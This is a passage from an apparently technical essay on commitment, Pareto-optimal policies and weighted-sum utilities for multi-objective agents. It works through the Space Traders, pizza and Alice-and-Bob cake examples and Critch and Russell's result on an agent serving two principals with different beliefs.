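The philosopher Edward McClennen called the alternative resolute choice, in which an agent's present and future selves cooperate on a plan that is good for all of them. The simplest version is to keep strictly to the first plan. Jaffray also examines a weaker commitment, where the agent rules out only moves that belong to no undominated plan. This is enough in Space Traders, where none of the five undominated policies takes Direct from B. Once the trader rules out that move, choosing one step at a time leads to Direct-Indirect. It isn't enough in the pizza example, where every acceptance and every refusal belongs to some undominated plan, but refusing both trades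 is dominated. Jaffray gives a more elaborate example of the same failure.

The usual objection to commitment is that a rational agent should reconsider its plan. A trader who has reached B has already escaped the pirates, so it is hard to see why that risk should affect the route home. Jaffray asks why a later self should obey a plan that it no longer considers best. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) adds that events may not go as the agent expected, especially over a long period. It also argues that an agent that cannot bind itself does better to make a plan it will want to follow.

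The objection is weaker against a policy that a designer fixes in advance, because a program doesn't reconsider the policy unless the designer makes it choose again at each step. The user also cares about the success rate over all trips, which falls to 81% if the trader switches to Direct at B. The policy already accounts for the trader's safe arrival there.

Unexpected news, however, can justify changing the policy. Suppose the trader learns at B that the Direct route home generally succeeds 98% of the time, instead of 90%. The Direct-Direct policy would then succeed 88.2% of the time, so the trader should switch to it. The trader should decide this by recalculating the whole policy from A with the new figure, because applying the threshold afresh at B would recommend Direct even without the news.

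An observer can't tell which criterion an agent uses from its commitment to Direct-Indirect. An ESR agent whose utility is 1 for a delivery within 16 units of time, and 0 otherwise, would choose the same policy, and it would still want to take Indirect when it reached B. From this policy alone, the observer could describe the agent as maximizing expected utility. That description would be wrong in other problems, where a deadline for each delivery and a success rate over all deliveries lead to different choices.

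### Why every undominated policy fits some set of weights

There is a sense in which commitment to an undominated policy always amounts to maximizing one utility, if the agent may randomise. The proof is geometric. Critch and Russell (2017) use a version of it in *Servant of Many Masters*, and it goes as follows for average returns on two objectives:

1. A mixture policy's average return is the same mixture of its component policies' averages. The set of achievable averages therefore has no dents or holes.
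2. Take an undominated policy with average return x. No achievable average is better than x on both objectives, so the achievable set doesn't overlap the region of points above and to the right of x.
3. Two convex sets that don't overlap always have a straight line between them, and here the line passes through x.
4. The line's slope gives a weight for each objective. Neither weight is negative, because the whole upper-right region lies on one side. Every achievable point lies on the other side, so no policy has a higher weighted sum than x.

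With more objectives, a plane or hyperplane replaces the line. In the pizza example, refusing both trades is never best. Accepting both is best if David's weight is between one-third and two-thirds. Above that range, the pair should accept only anchovy, and below it only pepperoni.

Critch and Russell also state the converse, that every policy with the highest weighted sum is undominated. This can fail if a weight is zero. With all the weight on the first objective, a policy with values (3,0) ties with one with values (3,1), even though the second dominates the first. Critch's earlier version, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), avoids the problem by calling a policy Pareto-optimal unless another policy is better for both parties.

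If the agent can't randomise, the argument fails at the first step, which is why no weighted sum selects Direct-Indirect. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that if the agent can randomise and the utility of the averages is strictly increasing, the best policy is a mixture of at most K deterministic ones, where K is the number of objectives.

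With these weights, the agent also doesn't need resolve to stick to its plan. In Space Traders, the two policies in the best mixture tie when a delivery is worth 90 units of time. At that exchange rate, Indirect also scores highest at B, so the trader would choose it there even without a prior commitment.

But this doesn't show that the trader had a single utility all along. One reason is that the weighted sum doesn't determine the choice. The two policies have the same weighted sum, so a trader who only maximized it could always follow Teleport-Indirect and succeed just 85% of the time. The trader still needs the 88% requirement to set the shares of the mixture.

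The other reason is that the weights depend on the problem. If the Indirect route from A took 15 units of time instead of 12, the same 88% requirement would make a delivery worth 110 units instead of 90. A true weighted-sum maximizer would keep its exchange rate and let the success rate change, whereas an SER agent with a threshold keeps the required success rate and lets the exchange rate change.

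### Who sets the weights, and when

The coherence argument also does not establish where the single utility comes from. For an ESR agent on an augmented state, the designer normally fixes the utility before training. With Pareto-conditioned networks and aspiration-based planners, the user chooses the target, so the agent has no preference of its own among targets.

Changing the target between episodes can cause a loss over time, though not within any one episode. Suppose a user can ask for (10,0), (0,10) or (6,6). Asking for (10,0) in one episode and (0,10) in the next gives an average of (5,5), which is worse than asking for (6,6) in both. This is a mistake if the user cares about the average, but not if the user cares about each episode separately.

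Sometimes the weights should change during an episode. Critch and Russell consider an agent that serves two people (its principals) who hold different beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

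No fixed weights can produce that plan, which gives each person an expected 27. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives Bob all of it if Alice's weight is below one-third, splits it if her weight is between one-third and two-thirds, and gives Alice all of it if her weight is above two-thirds. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy has to multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to the agent's observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice gets the whole cake. The agent doesn't need to remember its accumulated reward or rejected options to do this. With two principals, it only has to track the ratio of their weights.

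The agent that traded away its vehicle did so because it used one set of weights at the first swap and another at the second. The robot's weights can also change, but only by a rule that both owners accepted at the start. If the owners have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is the ordinary weighted sum from the hyperplane argument.

Alice and Bob can't both be right to expect 27, because the robot hands out only one whole cake, worth 30. If the true chance of red is 50%, each gets 15 on average, and splitting the cake would have been better for both. Whether the plan is dominated therefore depends on whose probabilities one uses, and the coherence argument alone doesn't determine whose to use.

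The proof also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and that the robot will carry out the policy they chose. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gains nothing by keeping to the agreement and would rather renegotiate. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if people are still willing to honour them after the implicit bets are settled.
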